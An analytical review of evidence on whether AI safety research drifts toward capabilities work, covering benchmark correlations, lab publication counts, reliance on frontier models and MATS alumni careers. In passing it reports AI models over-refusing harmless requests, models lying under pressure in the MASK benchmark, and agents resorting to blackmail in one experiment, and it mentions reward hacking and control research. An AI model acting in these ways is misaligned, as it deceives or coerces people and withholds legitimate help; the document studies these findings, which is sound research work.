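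Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) say in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that accuracy on BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. They found that BBQ accuracy was closer to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. This shows that companies still report a poor measure of bias, but not that they mean to mislead anyone.

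Ren and colleagues recommend that people who create new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores on them correlate with capability, and try to design benchmarks where that correlation is low. The Center for AI Safety, where many of them worked, now ranks models separately on capability and on risk. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes the center's risk index, which averages six tests of dangerous behaviour. Separate rankings make it easier to see where safety and capability differ, but the tests behind them still need checking.

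### What a correlation leaves open

Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training. Safety benchmark scores could therefore rise with capability even if capability had no effect on them. After a reader raised this objection online, one of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and might not hold for later models or new safety techniques.

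The results for base models partly answer the objection, because these models have had no chat training. Their scores still correlated with capability at 0.70 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on MT-Bench, so safety training after pretraining can't be the whole explanation. This check doesn't help with jailbreaks, because base models haven't been trained to refuse requests.

More capable models know more about biological weapons, but safety training can hide this by teaching them to withhold what they know. Desai and colleagues put 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored each of its 666 refusals as a wrong answer. If every strong model refused like this, more capable models might begin to get safer WMDP scores even though they still had the dangerous knowledge.

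A property that improves with capability can still matter. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such properties to capabilities researchers and work on problems that larger models won't solve. This is sensible if larger models solve the rest soon enough and well enough. But a model that gives dangerous medical advice half as often as its predecessor may still give it too often. Trends can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, and still larger models did better only later.

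The correlation test also can't show that a particular researcher advanced capabilities. If she alters an existing model's internal activity so that it stops saying things it represents as false, its TruthfulQA score might rise even though it has learned nothing new. The correlation of 0.81 describes differences between models, not the effect of changing one model. Measuring her method's effect on both safety and cap ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, would show whether it improved safety without also improving capabilities.

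Ren and colleagues reply that researchers don't stick to careful comparisons for long. Early work on image classifiers for blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers moved to measures that tracked capability more closely. This shift is better evidence of topic drift than any of the correlations, because it concerns what researchers chose to pursue over time. But it is only one example, and it doesn't show whether researchers' training caused the change.

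### Whether the pattern holds on newer models

Researchers have since tested whether more careful benchmarks can separate safety from capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues built a test that distinguishes honesty from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They give a model a task that rewards a false answer, such as writing a misleading press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in a neutral way to find out what it consistently answers. The model counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer was true.

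Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring could explain some of the fall in honesty, because a model with no consistent answer can't count as lying, and weaker models may have fewer consistent answers. Even so, the results are strong evidence that knowing more doesn't by itself make a model honest under pressure.

Desai and colleagues ran the broadest follow-up, testing 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. On average, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to tests of other kinds of safety. This held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later.

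But the average difference was only 0.04 for the older models and 0.06 for the newer ones. Desai and colleagues also ignored whether each correlation was positive or negative when they calculated this average. More capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests, so a company couldn't use those tests to present a capability gain as a safety gain. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests didn't follow the general pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so some of the apparent safety came from refusing too much.

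Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge therefore looks like either a capability benchmark or a distinct safety benchmark, depending on which score a researcher uses.

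The correlation also depends on how many models are tested. The one Wang and colleagues put at 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of 21 models on R-Judge's main score. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks and reports that scores depend on how researchers run the test as well as on the model.

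More recent models show the same gap between capability and some kinds of safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how 15 models handle situations involving human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score, yet it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. None of these studies repeats the 2024 analysis exactly, but together they suggest that its main distinction still holds: tests of what a model knows or can recognise often track capability, while tests of how it behaves often don't.

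Behaviour seems to depend more on what developers do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the differences to the effort companies put into their defences. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a biological misuse jailbreak for one leading model, but more than seven hours to find one for another model released six months later. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models with similar capability differed in safety depending on which company made them. Safety research on these behaviours therefore probably achieves something that capabilities research would not have.

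## What the publication record shows

If safety teams drift towards capabilities research, the topics of their papers should change over the years. At least some of the capabilities researchers who use safety results should also cite the safety papers. Researchers have counted safety papers by topic, employer and year, but have done much less to track who cites them.

### What AI companies publish

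Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, provided the research could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They gave each paper one topic and asked whether research on that topic might improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The possible gain in products' usefulness bears most directly on drift.

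| Topic | Papers | How the research might make products more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Models become more helpful, often quickly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Customers can use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Testers may learn how to make models more capable |
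| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little, and some remedies could limit models |
| Honesty | 3 | Answers become more reliable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Little, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | AI agents cooperate better |
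| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little, except by allowing wider use |

The top four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback, the largest, includes RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that were ready to use, because those would bring benefits sooner.

Usefulness explains the rest of the table less well. Delaney and colleagues thought honesty research would make products much more useful, yet found only three papers on it. They found 19 on interpretability, where the commercial benefit is indirect (their example is the Hyena architecture). Anthropic wrote roughly two thirds of those 19, and they suggest this may reflect its history and values more than incentives that all companies share.

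The count also leaves out the companies' unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to withhold some honesty research, because a safety method that improves products is worth hiding from competitors. They thought companies might also keep robustness research secret to avoid helping attackers. The published papers therefore probably understate how much of the companies' safety work overlaps with capabilities research. A team that drifted towards commercially valuable problems might publish less, and nobody outside the company would see the change.

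In a larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got half the credit.

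On this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. (The totals are not fully consistent, and another set gives 20% and 14%.) The companies' higher share is only limited evidence against the idea that working at a company draws researchers away from safety, because companies have more reason to hide capabilities research than most safety research. Anthropic, for example, has said that it generally doesn't publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress. If a company published all its safety research and none of its capabilities research, safety would make up 100% of its measured output however it divided its staff between the two.

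Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only about 4% of company papers dealt with matters such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion or copyright, compared with 6% of university papers. They blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. If safety covers harm of any kind, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, company researchers have moved from some safety problems to others. It is hard to tell whether they have also moved towards capabilities, because the study's alignment category includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and so could include a paper that mainly made a chatbot more helpful.

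The paper also reports a fall in publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. It links the fall to competition and to DeepMind's new responsibility for Google's Gemini models. Several universities also published less, so commercial secrecy may not fully explain the fall.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) comes closest to measuring change over time at each company. It covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers, which a language model sorted by title alone. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams, such as the one behind its coding tool Claude Code, began to publish more. Even if the company's priorities did change, its safety researchers could have kept working on the same problems.

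None of these counts can show topic drift within safety research, because papers are classified only as safety or non-safety. The 2017 RLHF paper and InstructGPT, for example, would both count as safety papers.

### Safety's share of all AI research

The broadest figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 articles. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research also grew.

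The share of papers about safety has since risen at the leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 on, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. It labelled nine as safety research in 2019 (0.3%), 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The number of other papers grew by about 8,300 between 2019 and 2026, more than eight for each additional safety paper. Most, but not all, of these were about capabilities.

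Most of this growth came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. The number without a connection rose from four to about 800, though the count probably missed some connections.

Many of the people who wrote those 800 papers probably trained in mainstream machine learning, since they publish at its main conferences. If so, the largest movement in the publication record is of capabilities-trained researchers into safety topics, the opposite of what the critics describe. A less encouraging possibility is that researchers kept doing similar work and started calling it safety. The classifier would miss some of this safetywashing, since it used only titles and abstracts. The count also doesn't measure how much a paper matters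 for serious risks, because language models proved poor at judging that.

Interpretability has the most conference papers on safety, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Control has nine and model organisms five. Robustness was the biggest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. That change was not obviously a move towards capabilities, since a more robust classifier has at least as much commercial value as an explanation of how it works. Conference papers also give an incomplete picture of what safety researchers choose to study, because many researchers publish on web forums instead.

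### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Some company leaders say that safety researchers have to work close to capabilities research because they need the strongest models. Anthropic made this case at length in 2023, arguing in part that large models might differ in kind from small ones, sometimes after sudden and unpredictable changes. It also argued that researchers had to learn how safety methods behave as models grow, and that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it. Anthropic admitted that the trade-off was difficult, because safety-minded researchers who stay at the frontier might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

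Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called the separation of safety from capabilities "a false dichotomy" and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to rise.

Critics reply that safety researchers already have more problems than they can study with existing models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that capabilities were "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the related argument that an organisation with good motives should race to build powerful AI first. They think more resources for safety research would do more to reduce the risk.

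In 2026 an analyst tested these claims on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored each one from 1 to 4 by how much its main result depended on advanced models:

1. The researchers needed no AI model, as in a mathematical proof about reward hacking.
2. Models well below the frontier were enough. One example is a robustness method that its inventors demonstrated on Llama 2 and older systems.
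3. Stronger models helped, but researchers could establish the main result without a frontier model. In one experiment on AI agents that resort to blackmail, frontier models made the finding more relevant to current products, but weaker models blackmailed people too.
4. The result required a frontier model. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, got this score because its inventors established the result on o1.

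The classifier scored 477 of the 521 contributions. It gave 59 of them a score of 1, 248 a 2, 157 a 3 and 13 a 4. The other 44 contributions had too little evidence to score.

| Contributions | Little or no dependence (1–2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Frontier model needed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most-cited quarter, adjusted for age | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
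| At least one frontier-lab affiliation | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Other known affiliations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The subfields differed widely. All 43 contributions on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3. Control and monitoring had the largest share of contributions that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%. That makes sense, since researchers can't learn much about containing a dangerous model by studying one too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's claim therefore fits some kinds of safety research much better than others.

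The need for frontier models did not grow over the period. Before 2023, 88% of contributions scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 61% in 2023, when researchers began using the new chat models, and then hardly changed. The share that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

Citations are the best evidence for the companies' view. Frontier labs contributed to 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations but to 52.0% of the most-cited ones. Better access to models may explain part of this, but fame and money probably help too. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI had about 4.5 times the odds of reaching the top 1% by citations, after accounting for topic. Even among the most-cited safety papers, only seven needed a frontier model.

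### How far to trust the scores

The analyst checked ten of the classifier's scores by hand and agreed with five. The other five differed by one point (a 2 versus a 3), and the classifier's score was higher in four of them. The 32.9% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high.

None of the ten involved a score of 4, so this check does not directly test the most important category. In a second check, the analyst scored the same 100 contributions with three sets of instructions, and even the set that favoured the companies' view put only 5% in the top category. The finding that few results needed frontier models therefore seems fairly secure, at least for this sample and this definition of need.

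The sample is a more serious problem. It includes only work that reviewers noticed and chose to list, and more than half of the scored items date from 2025. It excludes unpublished research inside the labs, which probably depends most on frontier models. Researchers outside the labs also tend to pick problems they can study with the models they have, so few papers will appear on a problem that only the labs can study, however important it is. The labs' own published work partly eases this last concern, since only 6.1% of it needed a frontier model even though lab researchers had better access.

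The scale also compares each contribution with the frontier of its own time. Llama 2 was well behind the best models when researchers tested the robustness method on it, but it would have been astonishing a few years earlier. Work that scores 2 can still depend on capabilities research, as long as that research is a few years old. In the 2023 jump, for example, safety researchers changed their methods as soon as capable chat models became available.

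The study is good evidence against the claim that most safety researchers need the newest models, and so against using that need to justify a job at a frontier lab, except in subfields such as control. It is weaker evidence that safety research would have advanced as fast if capabilities had not improved since 2019. It cannot show what researchers will need in order to study dangers that have yet to appear, which was a large part of Anthropic's argument.

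The scores also measure only how much safety research depends on capabilities, not how much capabilities research draws on safety. Researchers could study induction heads in small models, yet designers of new architectures still used the findings. Logical induction would score 1 and has no known use in capabilities research. A paper's score therefore doesn't predict whether capabilities researchers will use it.

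### Citations and co-authors

Measuring spillover from publications would require tracing citations from capabilities papers back to safety papers. No published study appears to have done this on a large scale, or to have compared safety researchers who trained in machine learning with those who came from other fields. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists an analysis of citation networks as possible future work. A reader of *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship on safety papers, recommended the same analysis.

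In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), researchers at CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, used a map that groups scientific papers by their citations to look for clusters with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. A possible starting point for studying drift would be to count the links on the same map between those clusters and the ones devoted to improving performance.

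Co-authorship provides some indirect evidence, because ideas travel between people who work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the division between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety, ethics or both. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same group.

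Safety and ethics authors are more separated than chance alone would produce. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors while keeping the network the same. With shuffled labels, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 16.9% with the real labels.

The evidence that a few people connect the two communities is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration would therefore exist in this network whoever worked on each subject. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed, so many researchers had at least touched on both subjects.

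*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of 1,780 AI safety papers and 1,770 AI ethics papers. Safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's growing capabilities, while ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and existing harms. Both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The two communities therefore share more concerns than one would expect from their co-authorships.

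Neither study measures the distance between safety and capabilities research, because both left out ordinary capabilities papers. But how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected their papers offers a clue. They took the ethics papers from two specialist conferences but found no equivalent peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to safety, so they gathered many of the safety papers from the websites of 35 research groups. Safety researchers who want peer review often submit to the conferences that capabilities researchers attend, which may make safety results easier for capabilities researchers to find than for ethics researchers.

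Roytburg and Miller could test this with the papers they have already collected. If safety researchers coauthor more papers with capabilities researchers than with ethics researchers, their results have more ways to spill over into capabilities research. But a coauthored paper wouldn't show that any results had spilled over, and some of these collaborations may have drawn capabilities researchers into safety.

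It is also unclear how freely ideas leave the companies. *What holds AI safety together?* examined 200 well-known safety papers and found researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind more insular than those at universities and non-profits. The conference count suggests more contact with outsiders. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers but led only 42, so they often helped on projects that others ran. The samples may explain the difference, since only the 200 well-known papers were hand-picked.

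### The study that is missing

To study how capabilities papers cite safety papers, researchers could collect every safety paper from the main conferences and the companies' websites in 2022, then find all the later papers that cite them. Readers who didn't know the study's purpose would classify each later paper as safety, capabilities or something else, and record whether it used the safety result or only mentioned it.

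The results would need to be corrected for the size of the two fields. Suppose researchers publish 9,000 capabilities papers and 1,000 safety papers, and 60 of the capabilities papers and 40 of the safety papers cite a certain result. Most of the citations come from capabilities research, but only 0.7% of capabilities papers cite the result, compared with 4% of safety papers. The 60 citations matter for estimating how much the result may have sped up AI, while the percentages are better for judging whether safety researchers write mainly for each other.

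A study of how often capabilities researchers build on safety papers would need a comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers from the same conferences and years. If they built on the ordinary papers three times as often as on the safety papers, a researcher who moved from ordinary machine learning into safety would probably contribute less to capabilities than before, even if capabilities researchers used some of her safety results.

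Someone could also use the same data to compare capabilities-trained researchers with teammates from other fields, classifying each author by doctoral subject and earliest publications. Jared Kaplan, for example, would count as a physicist. The comparison would be complicated because physicists and engineers often co-author papers.

Even a careful study would miss much of what happens inside AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. Frequent use of safety results in published capabilities papers would still be good evidence of spillover, but infrequent use could mean either that companies had little interest in those results or that they used them without saying so.

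## Where safety researchers come from and where they go

Papers rarely show that someone has left safety research, because a person who joins a capabilities team at an AI company may simply stop publishing. Career records are better evidence of career drift. Some of the most detailed records come from MATS, the mentoring programme for new safety researchers, which had trained 446 fellows by the start of 2026.

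### Newcomers' backgrounds

When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. Applicants to later cohorts became more highly educated. According to the table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% between the sixth and ninth cohorts, while the share with only a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. (The accompanying summary describes the opposite trend, and the tenth cohort's figures add up to only 75%, so both are best ignored.)

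None of these figures separates a PhD in machine learning from one in number theory, so they don't show how many newcomers are capabilities-trained. Comments from alumni suggest a mixture. One had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought staying would have made them a better engineer, because the job's technical problems were harder. Another planned to apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety.

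The programme's largest track, empirical research, favours people with engineering skills. MATS wants fellows on this track "whose primary tool is ML engineering, broadly construed", and who can run experiments on language models and learn quickly from the results. They should also be able to explain why their work would reduce the risks from advanced AI. People can learn these engineering skills in a product team, in a machine-learning PhD or on a short course taught by safety researchers, but only the first two are clearly mainstream training.

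### What selection rewards

About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest. On the empirical track, research skill made up 50% of the overall score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. The technical part was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so the two engineering skills made up 28% of the overall score. The top 600 or so applicants could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

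Applicants whose research was far from the mentors' topics lost more points than good engineering could easily make up. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. Suppose two applicants each score 8 out of 10 for research, one in a directly relevant area and the other in a distant one. The second applicant's 8 becomes 4.8, which lowers their overall score by 1.6 points. Machine-learning engineering counts for only 17.5% of the total, so that applicant would have to score about nine points higher on it to catch up.

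MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* works out which weights would best have predicted mentors' choices among 480 applicants who reached the final stage. Mentors ranked 65 of them.

| Attribute | Weight MATS used | Weight that best predicted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skill, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
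| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

Applicants' machine-learning engineering scores did not help predict whom mentors ranked. Mentors may still have considered this skill, since all 480 applicants had already passed a stage that rewarded it. People who score well on it probably also score well on software engineering, so the two are hard to separate. The new weights were only slightly better. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the new weights put the ranked applicant first 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the original weights.

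Interpretability mentors cared most about mathematics and research skill, while those working on control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills, according to an overview of the selection process by MATS (2026). After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had planned to screen more applicants for software engineering. Across three cohorts, however, a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. The 2026 overview recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

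In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, describes asking 31 senior people at safety organisations whom they needed. Most of the demand was for "iterators", researchers who advance an existing line of work through repeated experiments. That demand may be changing as coding agents take over some of the engineering.

An iterator can also make models more capable, so one who can't find a safety job may take a capabilities job instead. Safety jobs are scarce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole technical safety field has about 600 full-time equivalents, fewer than a third of the number of people who applied to MATS for one summer. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career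 capital* that the field has too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. One MATS alumnus had been applying for safety jobs "for years". People could therefore drift into capabilities work while still wanting to work on safety.

### The 2024 alumni survey

The 2024 survey covered MATS's first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were working on alignment or control: 49% in jobs or internships, and 29% doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

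MATS first published a figure of 7%, which wrongly included two people who had not finished the programme in that period. In September 2024, too late for the published statistics, two more alumni reported working on capabilities. Adding them would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS points out that other alumni also answered late.

The three described their jobs as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and work on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. During pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and gains most of its general ability, so the first is clearly a capabilities job. The second is a mixture, and the third sounds more like safety work. Another reader could count one, two or three capabilities jobs from the same descriptions.

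### The alumni who did not answer

The bigger uncertainty concerns the people who ignored the survey. If 72 people were 46% of the total, MATS had about 157 alumni from those programmes, and about 85 of them were silent. If s is the share of silent alumni in capabilities jobs, the share among all alumni is

(1 + 85 × s) / 157

The result depends almost entirely on s.

| Share of silent alumni in capabilities | Total in capabilities | Share of all alumni |
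|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, as among those who answered | 2 | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5 | 3% |
| 20% | 18 | 11% |
| 40% | 35 | 22% |

Alumni who had left for a pretraining team might well ignore a survey from a safety programme. But busy safety researchers ignore surveys too, so the alumni who didn't respond may not have been very different from those who did.

Later figures suggest that 11% is closer to the truth than 1.4%. By autumn 2025, MATS was reporting that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. If that is a share of all alumni and not just the ones MATS could trace, at most 20% work on capabilities. MATS staff have also said that about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which would put about 10% in capabilities if 80% are in safety. They didn't explain how they classified the jobs, but a training programme has no obvious reason to exaggerate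 how many of its alumni work on capabilities.

An independent count gives a lower figure. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine safety and governance fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

Clay judged the jobs quickly by eye and could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who have left safety might not do. Some of the 30 may work in security or policy rather than capabilities. On the other hand, several of the fellowships prepare people for governance work, and those people are unlikely to train models. If all 30 had come from MATS, the rate among its 218 would be about 14%, so Clay's figure is consistent with the eight-to-one ratio.

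### The 2025 survey

A larger MATS survey in 2025 is much less useful. It had 123 respondents, 106 of whom appear in MATS's table of outcomes by cohort. Weighted by cohort size, the table implies that 95% worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, so at least three quarters would have to be in both groups. In the most recent cohort, the figures are 94% and 100%.

The accompanying summary puts the share at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The summary also lists contacts and a stronger CV as the benefits alumni mentioned most, while the table puts research and technical skill first, with 32 mentions. The employer coding is probably wrong, and neither column is safe to use until MATS has corrected it.

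Even if the table's columns were correct, the survey would be weak evidence of career drift. Alumni chose whether to respond, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to do so. The table also shows what kind of organisation employed them, but not what they did there.

### Jobs at frontier labs

Working at a frontier lab does not necessarily mean working on capabilities. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately flawed models for researchers to study. According to MATS, alumni on the labs' safety teams generally described their work as alignment, and some also ticked the box for capabilities. Labs also employ lawyers, security engineers and policy staff. Counting everyone at a lab as working on capabilities would greatly overstate career drift.

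The opposite mistake is to count everyone at a self-described safety-minded company as a safety researcher. The two alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team may have joined because they trusted Anthropic more than its rivals, but pretraining has the same effect on a model whatever their employer intends.

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd says that "all safety work is capabilities work", because once people can steer AI, they want it to be more capable. This is a reasonable point about spillover from safety to capabilities, but a poor rule for classifying jobs.

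Moves between teams in the same company are especially hard to see from outside. The employer stays the same, and the job title may too, since a "member of technical staff" can work on almost anything. A whole safety team can also take on capabilities work without anyone changing jobs, as OpenAI's did with GPT-3. Publicly known moves tend to involve senior people. Ilya Sutskever, for example, went from leading OpenAI's research on more capable models to co-leading a new alignment team there in 2023.

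A survey taken on one date can also mislead. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to focus on alignment. He left Anthropic about six months later and then joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that develops AI models. A survey might have counted him as a safety researcher in autumn 2024 and as a capabilities researcher the following spring.

### Moves in both directions

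The critics' best-known recent example is Mechanize, a company that Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to found in April 2025. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where developers can train and test AI agents, and it says it aims to automate all work in the economy. Epoch is a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress, and much of its money had come from donors worried about AI risk. Critics in the safety community said that those donors had in effect paid to prepare the founders of a capabilities company, and some suspected that Epoch's research had been helping frontier developers all along.

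Mechanize's founders said that automating work would create vast abundance and much higher living standards. They have also argued that full automation will come no matter who builds it, and that people can only choose whether to speed it up. These two reasons don't fit together very well, because if Mechanize makes little difference to when automation arrives, it can't take much credit for the abundance either.

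Whether this was career drift depends on why the three had joined Epoch. Forecasts of AI progress are useful to both safety researchers and investors, and people can enjoy making them without wanting AI to slow down. Besiroglu and Erdil had said publicly that they expected AI to transform the economy more gradually than many safety researchers do, so they may have been acting on views they already held. The change of job probably required little retraining, because organisations that test AI systems and companies that train AI agents both need hard tasks that a computer can grade.

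People leave capabilities jobs as well. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement. Huamani mentions no new job, so Coxon's resignation is not yet a move into safety research. Likewise, safety researchers who resign in protest or lose their jobs when a lab closes their team haven't moved into capabilities unless they later take a capabilities job.

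MATS's totals give some sense of how many researchers go into safety and how many into capabilities, which famous departures can't show. If 80% of its 446 fellows work in safety or security and about 10% in capabilities, that is about 357 people in the first group and 45 in the second. The 357 would be roughly a third of the 1,100 full-time equivalents that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts in technical and non-technical safety work, while the 45 would be a far smaller share of the people working on capabilities.

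Defenders of training programmes make a similar argument with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each group. Half its graduates have gone into capabilities, yet the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a programme is harmful if a few of its graduates go into capabilities, but it assumes the ratio is what matters. Someone who thinks safety researchers mainly need more time would care about the 500 extra people speeding up AI.

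The argument also leaves out what the graduates would have done otherwise. A machine-learning engineer who joins a pretraining team after MATS may have returned to the career she would have had anyway, whereas a mathematician who learned to train language models at MATS and then took the same job is a real addition to capabilities research. The surveys would count both the same way.

### Following a cohort over time

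To measure career drift properly, researchers would have to follow a whole year's entrants, not just those who answer a survey. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* comes close. BlueDot offered places on its course to 342 people, judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety, and later looked each person up online. But BlueDot was assessing its own course, and its staff were looking for signs of safety work rather than moves into capabilities.

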